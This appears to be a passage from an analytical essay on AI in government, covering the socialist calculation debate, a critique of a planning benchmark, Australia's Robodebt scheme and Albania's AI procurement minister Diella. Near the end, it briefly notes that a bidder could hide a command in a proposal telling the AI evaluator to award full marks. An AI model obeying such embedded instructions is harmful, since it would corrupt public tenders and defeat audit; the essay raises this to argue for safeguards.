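In August 2026 Martin Sandbu, a *Financial Times* commentator, argued that AI might make a planned economy realistic for the first time. INDEP, a network of supporters of democratic planning, published an extract in *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026). Sandbu suggests that AI could do better than prices by "predicting who wants, needs or can produce what at what cost". The economist Acemoglu (2023) had already written that AI may have changed the situation, even if Hayek was right to prefer decentralisation.

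A Streetwise Professor post quotes Sandbu's sentence and attacks it. It argues that AI would learn people's wants and firms' costs from their transactions, but that those transactions would stop if AI allocated everything. A planner could avoid part of this problem by keeping shops, as Lange intended. But steelworks and cement works would still not trade with each other, and that was the trade Mises cared about. The post also objects that AI is tied to its past training data. This is less convincing, because a planning system could read current sales and stock figures.

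A better objection, from the Dutch pension investor APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), is that much of the information does not exist until somebody tries something. Consumers were not asking for an iPhone in 2006. AI can run experiments too, as APG grants, but somebody has to decide which experiments to fund and which failures deserve a second chance. In a market, an inventor turned down by one investor can try another. An IMF article (2025) attributes the failure of Zelenograd, a Soviet electronics centre near Moscow, to officials who controlled all the research from the capital, not to a lack of scientific talent. A planner could presumably fund rival teams and leave them alone, but only if it were willing to give up control, which greater intelligence does not guarantee.

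Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take the possibility of central control seriously, though they study firms more than whole economies. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, model a chain of cafés in which each local manager puts effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes. If head office directs all the cafés together, that effort becomes λ times as productive. A manager who owns her café but works without head office can still obtain a share α of its value. Central ownership is then certain to produce more in total if:

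λ > 1 + 3α

For example, if a manager could obtain half the value alone, coordination would have to make her effort more than 2.5 times as productive to guarantee that central ownership was better.

This result assumes that head office can use what the managers know. If managers cannot pass on their knowledge, head office gains nothing from owning an oven without the person who knows what to bake in it, and the chain does better when managers own their cafés. This is Hayek's conclusion, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens it by turning more of this knowledge into data. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers loved peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters may now know better from its sales records. Once head office can use such knowledge, the formula applies again, and so does the case for central control.

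Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less independent local managers, and find that early evidence largely supports this. Thinking Machines, an AI company, takes the opposite view, citing Hayek and calling productive knowledge "tacit, local, fleeting" (quoted in DBx, 2026). Both are probably right about different kinds of knowledge, and sales records are the kind that is easy to centralise. Even so, central planning might arrive through a company rather than a socialist government. APG imagines a single AI giant that controls much of production and works closely with the state, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that economic centralisation can lead to political centralisation.

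### An economy with two products

The basic calculation in this kind of planning comes from the economist Wassily Leontief. Industries use each other's products, so an economy has to make more of everything than its final users want. Take an invented economy that makes only steel and coal. Each unit of steel uses up 0.2 units of steel and 0.4 of coal. Each unit of coal uses up 0.3 units of steel and 0.1 of coal. Households and other final users want 10 units of steel and 20 of coal. Total output therefore has to satisfy two equations:

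steel = 0.2 × steel + 0.3 × coal + 10

coal = 0.4 × steel + 0.1 × coal + 20

The solution is 25 units of steel and 33.3 of coal. Making that much steel uses 5 units of steel and 10 of coal. Making that much coal uses 10 units of steel and 3.3 of coal, which leaves exactly 10 units of steel and 20 of coal for the final users.

For any number of products, economists write the same thing as x = Ax + d. Here x is the list of total outputs, d is the list of final demands, and A is the table of input requirements, with rows (0.2, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.1) in the example. Solving for x gives:

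x = (I − A)⁻¹d

where I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1. A planner can also reach the answer in rounds. Making the 10 units of steel and 20 of coal requires another 8 and 6, making those requires another 3.4 and 3.8, and later rounds shrink by about half each time. The totals approach 25 and 33.3. If the industries used up more than they produced, the rounds would grow instead, and no plan could meet the demand.

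Computers can now do the calculations for an economic plan almost instantly. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) reports a run with 2,600 sectors that took less than a hundredth of a second. Cockshott and Cottrell were right that the size of the calculation is not the obstacle.

The table A is much harder to get. Suppose the steelworks' managers want a stockpile of coal and report that a unit of steel needs 0.5 units of coal when it needs 0.4. The planner will then order 36.8 units of coal instead of 33.3, and 26.3 of steel instead of 25. The equations will still balance, so the planner can't detect the false report from the calculation. In a market the managers could exaggerate too, but they would have to pay for the extra coal.

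### The benchmark and its results

Fernández Salguero's main experiment, from June 2026, compares a planner with two kinds of market in simulated economies. Each simulated world has 150 sectors, ten regions, seven groups of people with different needs, and 140 firms. The planner receives demand figures with an average error of about 3 per cent, solves Leontief's equation, and gives priority to essential goods. In the ordinary market, firms adjust what they produce over ten rounds as prices respond to shortages and surpluses. The enhanced market has smoother prices and larger emergency supplies.

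A separate part of the program then scores each system on eleven kinds of loss, including shortages, inequality, corruption, pollution and rights violations. It combines these scores into a single figure, where lower is better, using 25 sets of random weights because people disagree about which losses matter most.

| Result | Planner | Market | Enhanced market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss in ten training worlds | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
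| Mean loss in five further worlds | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Mean loss in 100 additional worlds | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.287 |
| Unmet demand for essentials in a fuel crisis | 7.7% | 78.1% | 67.2% |

The planner won in every simulated world. Another program searched for conditions, such as cyberattacks or transport failures, that would make the planner do worse than the enhanced market, and found none. It came closest in a world short of capacity, where the planner's loss was 96 per cent of the enhanced market's under the least favourable weights. But the search took only eighteen steps through ten kinds of trouble, so it could easily have missed such conditions.

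Such one-sided results usually mean that something is wrong with the comparison, and Fernández Salguero explains the problem. The firms ignore the production table A, while the planner uses it to set a target for every sector. The firms make steel without buying coal, which spares them some difficulties but also means that an order for steel never increases demand for coal.

The market also has large gaps. The program assigns each of the 140 firms to one of the 150 sectors at random, and in a representative world 61 sectors, or 40.7 per cent, had no firm at all. The chance that a given sector gets none of the 140 firms is (149/150)¹⁴⁰, or about 39 per cent, so one should expect about 59 empty sectors. No firm may move into an empty sector, however high the price there rises, whereas real entrepreneurs would surely notice the unmet demand. Running another hundred worlds could not correct this,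 because every one of them had the same rule.

The figures for the fuel crisis have a similar explanation. The planner has a rule that raises the supply of essentials towards at least 94 per cent of demand wherever capacity allows, and unmet essential demand is one of the main measures in the scoring. Neither market has rationing, public procurement or any similar rule, though real market economies use all of these in emergencies. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a rule protecting essentials, which would be useful under either system.

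The simulation barely tests Hayek's objection. The planner receives the true production table, every sector's capacity, and an average of the local information that Hayek thought no centre could collect. Only the demand data and the local information contain errors. A planner who relied on managers for the table might do much worse, for the reason illustrated by the false coal report.

### A planner who cannot abuse power

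The program also fixes the planner's rights violations at zero, an assumption that matters for any institution that AI might run. The search for weaknesses could turn up a setting called "institutional capture", in which a group takes over the institution for its own ends, and the captured planner would still violate nobody's rights.

Planning gives the planner a great deal of power over other people. To check the steelworks' coal figures, a planner needs inspectors and some way to punish false reports. To move supplies to essential industries, the planner has to take them from someone who may object. A government could use the same powers to give food to its supporters, seize a rival's factory or suppress reports of a shortage. The program assumes that none of this happens, so it leaves out the reason people want to be able to remove a planner. Nobody in the simulated worlds can appeal against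 a decision or replace the planner, and being able to do so would not improve the scores.

Letting the planner violate rights would not be enough to fix the test, because the scoring adds all the losses together. Suppose violations ran from 0 to 1 and counted for 0.12 of the total, roughly the minimum weight the program is meant to give them. A planner with the worst possible record would then have a mean loss of 0.102 + 0.12 = 0.222 in the training worlds, still lower than the enhanced market's 0.268. Fernández Salguero suggests treating basic rights as limits instead. The test would reject any outcome that crossed them, however much bread it delivered, and compare only the rest. The program would also have to derive violations from what planners and firms do, such as spying on people, rationing unfairly or enforcing exploitative contracts, and apply the same rules to both.

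A fair test would need the same production table for everyone, so that firms had to buy inputs such as coal and planners had to wait for them. Firms could enter empty sectors at a cost, and planners would pay a similar cost to build new plants. Each participant would see only what someone in that position could see, and could lie about it. Fernández Salguero also wants data from a real country, and some test worlds designed by outsiders after the rules are final. He expects the planner would then win less often.

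He also proposes regional and sectoral planners with their own budgets, who could bargain with the centre and appeal against its targets. This would be much closer to what Beer wanted than the single planner in the program. The simulation could then measure how much delay and duplicated work local independence causes, and how much harm it prevents when the centre is wrong. The programmer would still have to decide what happens when a region refuses an order and the centre insists.

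## Robodebt: automated welfare debts in Australia

Real governments, unlike the planner in Fernández Salguero's simulation, can violate people's rights. Between July 2015 and November 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government used an automated system to demand at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 current and former welfare recipients. It had no proper legal basis for these debts, as it admitted in the class action that led to the Federal Court's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

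The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its agency Centrelink, designed and ran the scheme. The Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law. Most of what the public knows about how the two departments worked together comes from a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), and from the investigations and lawsuits that followed it.

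### How averaging created debts

Australian law bases each fortnight's benefit payment on what the recipient earned in that fortnight, so recipients report their earnings by the fortnight. The tax office's figures cover a whole year. To compare the two, Robodebt spread a person's annual earnings evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging. If the average was higher than the earnings the person had reported, the system sent them a request to explain the difference. Anyone who did not supply enough evidence received a demand for repayment.

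Take someone who earns A$13,000 from July to December, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and then loses the job and claims benefits from January to June. She correctly reports no earnings for those thirteen fortnights. The system divides A$13,000 by 26 and assigns A$500 to every fortnight of the year, so she appears to have hidden A$6,500. Suppose that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. The debt is then:

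13 × 0.5 × (500 − 100) = A$2,600

She owes nothing, but someone who actually earned A$500 every fortnight and concealed half of it would have the same annual total. The total combines 26 fortnightly figures into one, and dividing it by 26 cannot recover them.

Averaging works for people with steady pay, but few recipients had it. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed the department's data for the Royal Commission. According to the ANU Reporter, he found that almost no recipients with earnings had a completely stable income from work while Robodebt was running. Whiteford wrote in The Conversation that students were especially likely to get a wrong result because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

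### Who had to prove the debt

Centrelink had used averaging before 2015, but only as a last resort. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a compliance officer would usually try to contact the recipient and look for information from other sources, such as employers, and would average only if the search failed. Robodebt used averaging without this search. Two of the officials who developed the scheme honestly believed that this made no difference in principle, but in practice it removed the step at which somebody might have noticed that a debt was false. Dropping the search also made the scheme's scale possible. The original plan was for 866,857 interventions and savings of about A$1 billion.

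Robodebt recipients had to prove that they didn't owe the debt, although the burden of proof normally falls on whoever claims it. Sometimes they needed payslips from as far back as the 2010–11 tax year. A person who had moved house, or whose employer had closed, might have no way of proving their case.

The system also treated silence as confirmation of the debt. Silence is evidence of a debt only if people who owe money are less likely to reply than people who don't, and nobody seems to have checked. Any given recipient was also unlikely to owe money in the first place. Welfare fraud was minuscule on the evidence before the Royal Commission, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), although honest mistakes in reporting would have been more common. Robodebt billed welfare recipients who did not answer in time, whereas under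 Cybersyn's design a factory that had not fixed a problem in time could expect help from the level above.

The government collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. It deducted money from later benefits, took tax refunds and money from bank accounts, and hired private debt collectors. In 2017, Centrelink took A$11,500 without warning from the account of Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother, Michael West Media reported in *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). Other recipients told the Federal Court of anxiety, thoughts of suicide and the shame of being branded welfare cheats. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

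### Where the warnings stopped

The Social Services department's own lawyers gave the earliest warning in late 2014, before the scheme existed. They advised that the law required officials to consider actual fortnightly income, so averaging might not be consistent with it. The warning reached ministers in a minute dated 12 February 2015, which stated that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed the minute on 20 February and agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary changes.

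The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that, a week later, Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, misled officials at Social Services by telling them that the revised plan would not involve averaging. He deleted the reference to averaging from the proposal for Cabinet and added a statement that the method of assessing income would not change. Cabinet's spending committee approved the scheme on 25 March, as part of a budget submission containing 51 proposals.

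Withnell's deception is only part of the explanation. By the day of the Cabinet decision, the two officials he had misled knew that the scheme would use averaging after all. They had come to accept the view at Human Services that averaging was still a last resort, as before, and needed no new law. So they dropped their objection, and the proposal to ministers stated that no legislation was required.

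After the letters went out, recipients, their advocates and journalists began to complain, and by the end of 2016 they were publicly questioning the scheme's accuracy and legality. Human Services paused it in January 2017 for improvements but kept the averaging. The minister for human services, Alan Tudge, used information about recipients in the media to distract from the criticism. The Royal Commission called this an abuse of power, in a passage quoted in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved the latest compensation.

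Front-line staff were well placed to see false debts, but they apparently had few ways to make managers listen. The Royal Commission recommended consulting them on new programs, giving them an open way to send feedback, and having a process to make managers respond.

Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. It ruled against averaging in numerous cases, but each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the scheme continued for everyone else. The Royal Commission wanted the departments to tell senior officials about significant rulings, and the tribunal's successor to publish important first-level decisions on social security. Presumably, many of the earlier decisions had been filed without being published or passed on to senior officials.

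The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, had a better chance of stopping the scheme. He opened an investigation in January 2017. At a meeting that month, officials from Social Services did not tell his staff about the 2014 legal advice. When his office asked for legal advice in February, the department sent the old advice with a new, more favourable opinion. The Royal Commission found that the new opinion was wrong and that its author had written it under pressure. It also found that the department had falsely said the old advice was about a different plan. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled him.

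Doubts arose twice more inside Human Services. In 2017 the department paid the consultants PwC for a report on the scheme's problems but never received the final version. The Royal Commission found that the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, had told PwC not to provide it, to keep the scheme's illegality from the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no corrupt conduct by Campbell, and no record of such an instruction in the documents it obtained from PwC. In 2018 Campbell's successor, Renee Leon, asked the chief counsel whether the scheme was lawful. The Royal Commission found that the chief counsel had dishonestly overstated the arguments in its favour, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared her of corruption too.

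In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of the averaging did not comply with social security law, and this opinion ended the scheme. The department's lawyers had suggested much the same nearly five years earlier.

Beer's algedonic signal, an alarm that bypasses the normal reporting chain, might have helped with the tribunal rulings. If the department had measured the share of challenged debts that turned out to be false, a rise in that figure could have gone straight to its head, whether or not a manager was willing to report it. But somebody would have had to choose that measure, and the officials in charge had promised savings. An alarm would also have added little by the start of 2017, when, in the Royal Commission's words, the scheme's "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty became apparent". The people at the top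 had already heard the warnings, and they continued the scheme for almost three more years. An alarm for AI agents would be just as little use if it ended with the person who had ordered the work.

### Did anybody decide?

*The Unaccountability Machine*, a 2024 book by the economist Dan Davies that draws heavily on Beer, uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which no identifiable person has to answer for a decision. For example, a passenger who loses a seat on a flight can shout at the employee at the gate, but the employee is following a policy they cannot change, and the passenger cannot reach whoever wrote it.

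No official examined a person's case before the Robodebt letter arrived demanding repayment. Recipients who phoned spoke to someone who had not made the decision, and telling that person about missing payslips did not change the rule that produced the debt.

The description fits less well higher up, because people made the decisions and investigators have named them. The Royal Commission referred six people to the anti-corruption body in a sealed chapter in July 2023. *Operation Myrtleford* found in March 2026 that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, had not. Withnell and Wilson had both retired. The investigators referred neither of them to prosecutors, because they lacked the admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Witnesses in such an investigation have to answer questions, and a criminal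 court cannot use the key admissions they made.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first decided, in April 2024, to take no action on the referrals. After complaints, the inspector who oversees the commission found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six people referred. Geoffrey Nettle, an independent lawyer, then reconsidered the matter and decided that the investigation should go ahead. The later findings of corruption depended on this outside check on the commission.

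The two inquiries disagree most sharply about Morrison. The Royal Commission held that he knew from the February minute that the plan needed new legislation, so he should have asked why the proposal a few weeks later said the opposite. The National Anti-Corruption Commission replied that ministers had to rely on what department heads had signed. Before a budget, the spending committee met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks and worked mostly from finance department summaries. If Morrison had asked, officials would probably have told him they now understood the law better.

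That is a reasonable defence against a charge of dishonesty, which the investigators were examining, but a weaker one against the charge that he failed to do his job, because an honest minister can still fail to ask an obvious question. Morrison claimed in his *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026) that the report had also shown his evidence about earlier averaging to be "not untrue". The report found that the earlier practice existed, but left open whether anyone had told him about it before Cabinet decided.

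The defence also explains how an accountability sink can form among people who all sign their names. The minister relied on the finance department's summary, which relied on the proposal. The departments' heads backed the proposal and relied on their staff, some of whom Withnell had misled. Nearly everyone could say they had relied on somebody else. The convention of ministerial responsibility exists to prevent this by making a minister answer to parliament for a department's actions, regardless of personal fault. Morrison did apologise for the scheme as prime minister in June 2020 (APRA, 2024), and taxpayers have paid the compensation.

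Davies's term therefore describes the recipients' experience better than the cause. Identifiable people chose the rule, and some hid its defects. Naming an official responsible for each automated decision would not have been enough, since Withnell already had a title and a job description. Outsiders also needed the documents. In 2021 Justice Murphy of the Federal Court saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had never seen. In 2026 Beach thought that a case for misfeasance (knowing or reckless abuse of public office) was even stronger for the years from 2017. The parties settled, so no court has decided that claim.

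Under that settlement, the government will pay up to A$548.5 million, on top of A$112 million from 2021. Most people who qualify can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment, which may result in a larger payment. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the individual payments are expected to start in mid-2028, nine years after the scheme ended.

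The New Daily (2026) puts Robodebt's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is almost exactly the sum of the two settlements and the A$1.763 billion in withdrawn debts, so the figure seems to include as losses a great deal of money that the government had no right to demand. The settlements alone come to A$660.5 million. The budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

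### A rule simple enough to check by hand

Robodebt used no machine learning. Its main calculation was a division that any recipient with a year's payslips could have checked, and the first lawyers to object to it did not need to see any code. Robodebt is therefore poor evidence about AI systems whose reasoning nobody can follow.

An AI system might even have avoided the worst of Robodebt. Compliance officers' searches for evidence were expensive because people had to do them. AI agents could now read payslips, write to employers and compare dates for a small fraction of the cost, and a department could refuse to issue any debt until they had done so. The false debts came from a decision to do without evidence, and a government could make the same decision again with much better software.

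AI could also make the errors harder to challenge. All the Robodebt debts depended on the same rule, so one legal opinion undermined the whole scheme, and hundreds of thousands of people could sue together. A system that assessed each person's circumstances separately might make just as many false accusations without a common flaw that a court could identify. The Royal Commission recommended that departments publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions and explain the process in plain language. That would have quickly exposed the use of income averaging. Publishing the same information about a large neural network would reveal much less, so the commission's recommendation for a body to audit automated decisions would matter more.

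The Ombudsman was independent and investigated the right subject, but he depended on the departments for evidence. An inspector of an AI-run office would have the same problem if the office chose which records to provide, however good the inspector's own tools were. The Royal Commission recommended legally requiring department heads to help the Ombudsman and giving him a further power to obtain information. The prime minister's department told the National Anti-Corruption Commission in February 2026 that the government had implemented both recommendations.

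## Albania's AI minister and control of public tenders

Albania's government said it was putting software in charge of public contracts, a claim Australia's government never made about welfare debts. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama named an AI system called Diella (Albanian for "sun") to his new cabinet. He said it would make public tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for government contracts, "100% free of corruption". According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), he expected Diella to be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism.

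Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and EU officials reported in November 2025 that it had made progress but that corruption remained widespread in sensitive sectors. Koha, a Kosovan news site, quotes Rama as explaining that fairness is difficult in Albania because it is "a country of cousins". A tender official may well have a cousin with a building firm. Software has no relatives to favour, but the people who write its instructions may have the same conflict of interest as the official.

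### The minister's legal standing

Diella's title is unclear. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) calls Diella the minister for public procurement, while The Albanian Mechanism's *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate* calls it the minister of state for artificial intelligence. President Bajram Begaj's decree appointing Rama as prime minister also made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so a human is legally responsible for Diella.

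The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. When Rama presented Diella to parliament, opposition members banged their desks and shouted over him until the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. The actor Anila Bisha later sued the government, alleging that it had used her face and voice for the avatar without permission. The government denies this.

If Rama is responsible, the title of minister adds little to anyone's powers, and the constitutional objection is mostly about dignity. The tenders raise a practical problem, because a company that loses a contract needs to know which official or body made the decision so that it can appeal. Diella, which the German broadcaster DW describes as having "No body. No signature. No passport", can't fill that role. Rama planned to transfer powers over tenders to Diella step by step, but anticor.world (2025) noted that some media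 had pointed out that the government gave no details of any human oversight.

### What Diella does

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where Albanians get documents and public services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which runs e-Albania, developed Diella with Microsoft, using OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Nicole Anliker of the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* writes that AKSHI reports directly to the prime minister.

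The promotion changed little at first. DW found that Diella still appeared on the portal as a smiling avatar that greeted users with simple answers. The avatar also spoke at international conferences, according to Jakes's *New York Times* article *Diella's creators accused of corruption*. In August 2026, eleven months after the appointment, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* reported only that Diella would "eventually" help monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders.

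In October 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said that the government would start using AI in procurement that autumn and would track public money from the tender to the tax invoice, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*. The timetable is doubtful, because a government notice, MIA's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives her target as the autumn of the following year. The occasion was an agreement under which UNOPS, the United Nations agency that specialises in procurement, would advise Albania's central purchasing operator for six months.

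On 17 November the government presented a new model of centralised purchasing, which Diella's avatar introduced in a video. *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (Kalemi, 2026) gives the government's slogan as less bureaucracy and more transparency and security. Rama wanted procurement to have its own administration and local governments to join the central system. He also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella. *Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (Kiko, 2026) describes Diella's role as helping businesses.

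Helping a company through a tender is useful, but it is very different from choosing the winner. No published account up to that date describes a contract that Diella had evaluated or awarded, so its record can't show whether AI makes tenders less corrupt. In this respect it is like Cybersyn's operations room, which impressed visitors but never went into use. But Cybersyn was meant only to advise people, while Rama had promised a system that would make the decisions itself.

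The centralised purchasing may matter more than the avatar. A central office can employ specialists and buy in bulk, and it leaves fewer officials for a company to bribe, but each one is worth more to bribe. Someone who writes the specification for one town's school computers can favour a friend in that town, and the losing supplier can try the next town. If one person writes it for every school in the country, the losing supplier has no other schools to try.

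### The case against AKSHI's managers

In December 2025 Albania's special prosecution office against corruption and organised crime, SPAK, took action against eight people in a case about tenders at AKSHI. A court placed the agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest. According to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025), the others included a senior Tirana police officer, whom the authorities suspended, and three businessmen.

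Prosecutors have investigated 19 of the agency's tenders, with a combined ceiling of about 5.9 billion lek (€59 million). They allege that officials chose winners in advance, inflated contract values, and steered millions of euros to companies linked to two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj. They also allege kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. According to IntelliNews, summarising an investigation by the journalists' network OCCRP, prosecutors believe that in 2025 someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him to make him withdraw his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

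None of these cases had reached a verdict by the end of August 2026. Prosecutors had charged Karçanaj and Delibashi with violating procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, and had also charged two technology company owners. OCCRP reported in August that prosecutors had not yet indicted any of them. A special court approved the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, but an appeal court later overturned part of the prosecutors' request. French police arrested Beqiraj in July after he flew a light aircraft into restricted airspace near a nuclear power station, and Albanian police arrested Agasi a month later.

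The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development. A former deputy prime minister, Arben Ahmetaj, has separately accused Agasi of acting as a go-between for Rama and criminal groups. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) stresses that the AKSHI investigation has not established this.

Rama's office did not answer questions when the case broke. He later said he would not judge it until the investigation was over and acknowledged the importance of the anti-corruption bodies, according to Charter97. The same report quotes Andi Hoxhaj, a Balkans specialist at King's College London, as saying the government had not interfered in the investigation. The government also says that anyone checking Diella's work will be able to audit it. In November 2026 Rama said that SIGMA, an OECD and EU programme that assesses public administration, had given Albania the best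 rating in the region, and that procedures without competition had fallen by 92.3 per cent.

Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement, which goes further than the known facts. Nobody has shown that the avatar concealed any contract, and it didn't stop prosecutors from finding their evidence. But it is fair to criticize Rama for giving the job of building an impartial judge of tenders to an agency that ran large tenders of its own, some of them classified as state secrets.

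The prosecutors allege that people frightened the rival companies. Even if nobody could bribe or frighten Diella, as Rama said, that would not help a bidder who was too scared to complain.

### How the criteria choose the winner

Suppose the state receives two bids to supply scanners. Company A asks for €1 million and has completed two similar contracts. Company B asks for €1.3 million and has completed five. The AI scores the bids on price and experience, giving the better bid on each criterion 100 points and the other a proportional score. B therefore gets 77 points for price (1 ÷ 1.3), and A gets 40 for experience (2 ÷ 5). Each bid's total depends on how much each criterion counts.

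| Weight on price | Weight on experience | Company A | Company B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 88.0 | 81.5 | A |
| 60% | 40% | 76.0 | 86.2 | B |

A wins whenever price counts for more than about 72 per cent. An official who knows roughly what the two companies will offer can therefore choose the winner by choosing the weights, without tampering with the software, which calculates the scores correctly in either case. Requiring at least four similar contracts would be cruder but just as effective, because it would exclude A before scoring began.

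A buyer can have honest reasons for either choice. It might reasonably pay more for experience, for example, if a broken scanner would close a port. This sort of favouritism is therefore hard to prove, and replacing the officials who score the bids would do little to stop it, because their discretion would pass to whoever writes the criteria.

In a separate Albanian case, prosecutors allege that Belinda Balluku, then deputy prime minister, helped fix tenders for Tirana's ring road. According to Vox News' *Almost zero competition in the 450 million Euro Grand Ring Road project*, they say that four days before the bids were opened, she directed a group of companies towards one of the tenders and told a likely winner to stay out of the others. If this is true, an AI that began work when the bids arrived would have started after the winners were chosen.

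Control over the data matters too. In the AKSHI case, prosecutors accuse three businessmen of helping the scheme through fictitious invoices and sham participation in tenders. Suppose that somebody scares off company A, and two of B's friends bid €1.4 million and €1.5 million. The AI receives three bids and correctly picks B's as the cheapest, and the tender counts as competitive. This possibility is a reason for caution about Rama's 92.3 per cent figure, although it isn't evidence that sham bids produced the fall.

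Finally, an engineer who maintains the system could add an instruction to treat a certain kind of certificate as a sign of quality, then remove it after the award. The engineer's superiors or a minister could order this. Even an innocent update can affect an award, because a newer model may evaluate the same bid differently. AKSHI, the agency that would hold these powers, answers to the prime minister.

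AI could still help fight corruption. A program that read every tender could detect that the same three firms take turns winning, that two supposed rivals submitted documents with the same spelling mistakes, or that the state was paying twice the usual price for a printer. A Tirana Times report on AKSHI's contractors describes very high profits as one of their distinctive features, and a computer could have flagged those profits long before prosecutors arrived. But a warning has to reach somebody who wants to act on it, and if the charges are true, AKSHI's management would have been the wrong people to receive it.

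### Publication, appeal and audit

The government would have to publish the criteria and their weights before anybody bids, along with the name of the official who approved them and the reasons. Afterwards it would have to publish all the scores. Publishing the system's complete instructions is more debatable, because a bidder could then write a proposal to exploit them, or hide a command in it for the AI to award full marks. A sensible compromise would be to publish the criteria and give the full instructions to an independent auditor. Classified tenders would need such an auditor even more, since the public would see nothing.

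A losing company would need to appeal to a body that neither runs the system nor reports to the people who do. That body would have to be able to suspend the contract, review both the criteria and the scoring, and replace the decision. It should also be free to continue an appeal after the company withdraws it, because prosecutors in the AKSHI case think some appeals were withdrawn under threat. Continuing the appeal would reduce the incentive to kidnap the person who filed it.

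The promise that Diella's work will be auditable means little until the government says who will audit it and what they will see. An auditor would need the bids as they arrived, the exact version of the model, its instructions, and a record of every later change and who made it. Someone other than AKSHI would also have to keep those records. In Australia the Ombudsman had to rely on documents from the departments he was investigating, and he reached the wrong conclusion.

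The auditor should also be able to rerun the decision many times, because language models can give different answers to the same question. If bidder B wins 98 of 100 runs, the original result was at least stable, but if B wins only 55, the state has awarded a large contract almost at random, even if everyone was honest. Microsoft or OpenAI might have retired the model by the time an appeal is heard, so the state's contract with them would have to guarantee access to old versions.

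An audit could not settle every dispute. Vox News reported in May 2026 that AlbaScan had been announced as the winner of a tender for electronic gates at two ports, eight days after prosecutors seized the company on 22 April in connection with the AKSHI case. This looks terrible, but a seizure does not prove guilt, and a rule against every company under investigation would let a prosecutor decide who wins contracts. Somebody has to choose the rule, and if an AI system applied it, the people who chose it could avoid the blame. Diella would then become what Dan Davies calls an accountability sink.

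### Who could stop it

Rama set the goal, and AKSHI, an agency under him, built the system and would hold most of the information. He is also formally responsible for it. Voters, parliament, the courts and the prosecutors have the power to correct him, and the prosecutors have so far been much more effective than the others. Their office, SPAK, began work in 2019. It has brought cases against ministers, members of parliament and mayors, and it did not need AKSHI's permission to investigate the agency.

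That kind of investigation depends on people. The evidence against Balluku includes messages between her and an official, and companies that lose a tender can complain or testify. If AI did the officials' work, fewer people could refuse a corrupt order or describe it to a prosecutor. This is a milder form of the danger that Forethought sees in replacing soldiers with AI. Software can keep a better record than any official, so prosecutors might gain more from the logs than they lost in witnesses, but only if the people under suspicion couldn't delete the logs.

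### The dispute among AI companies

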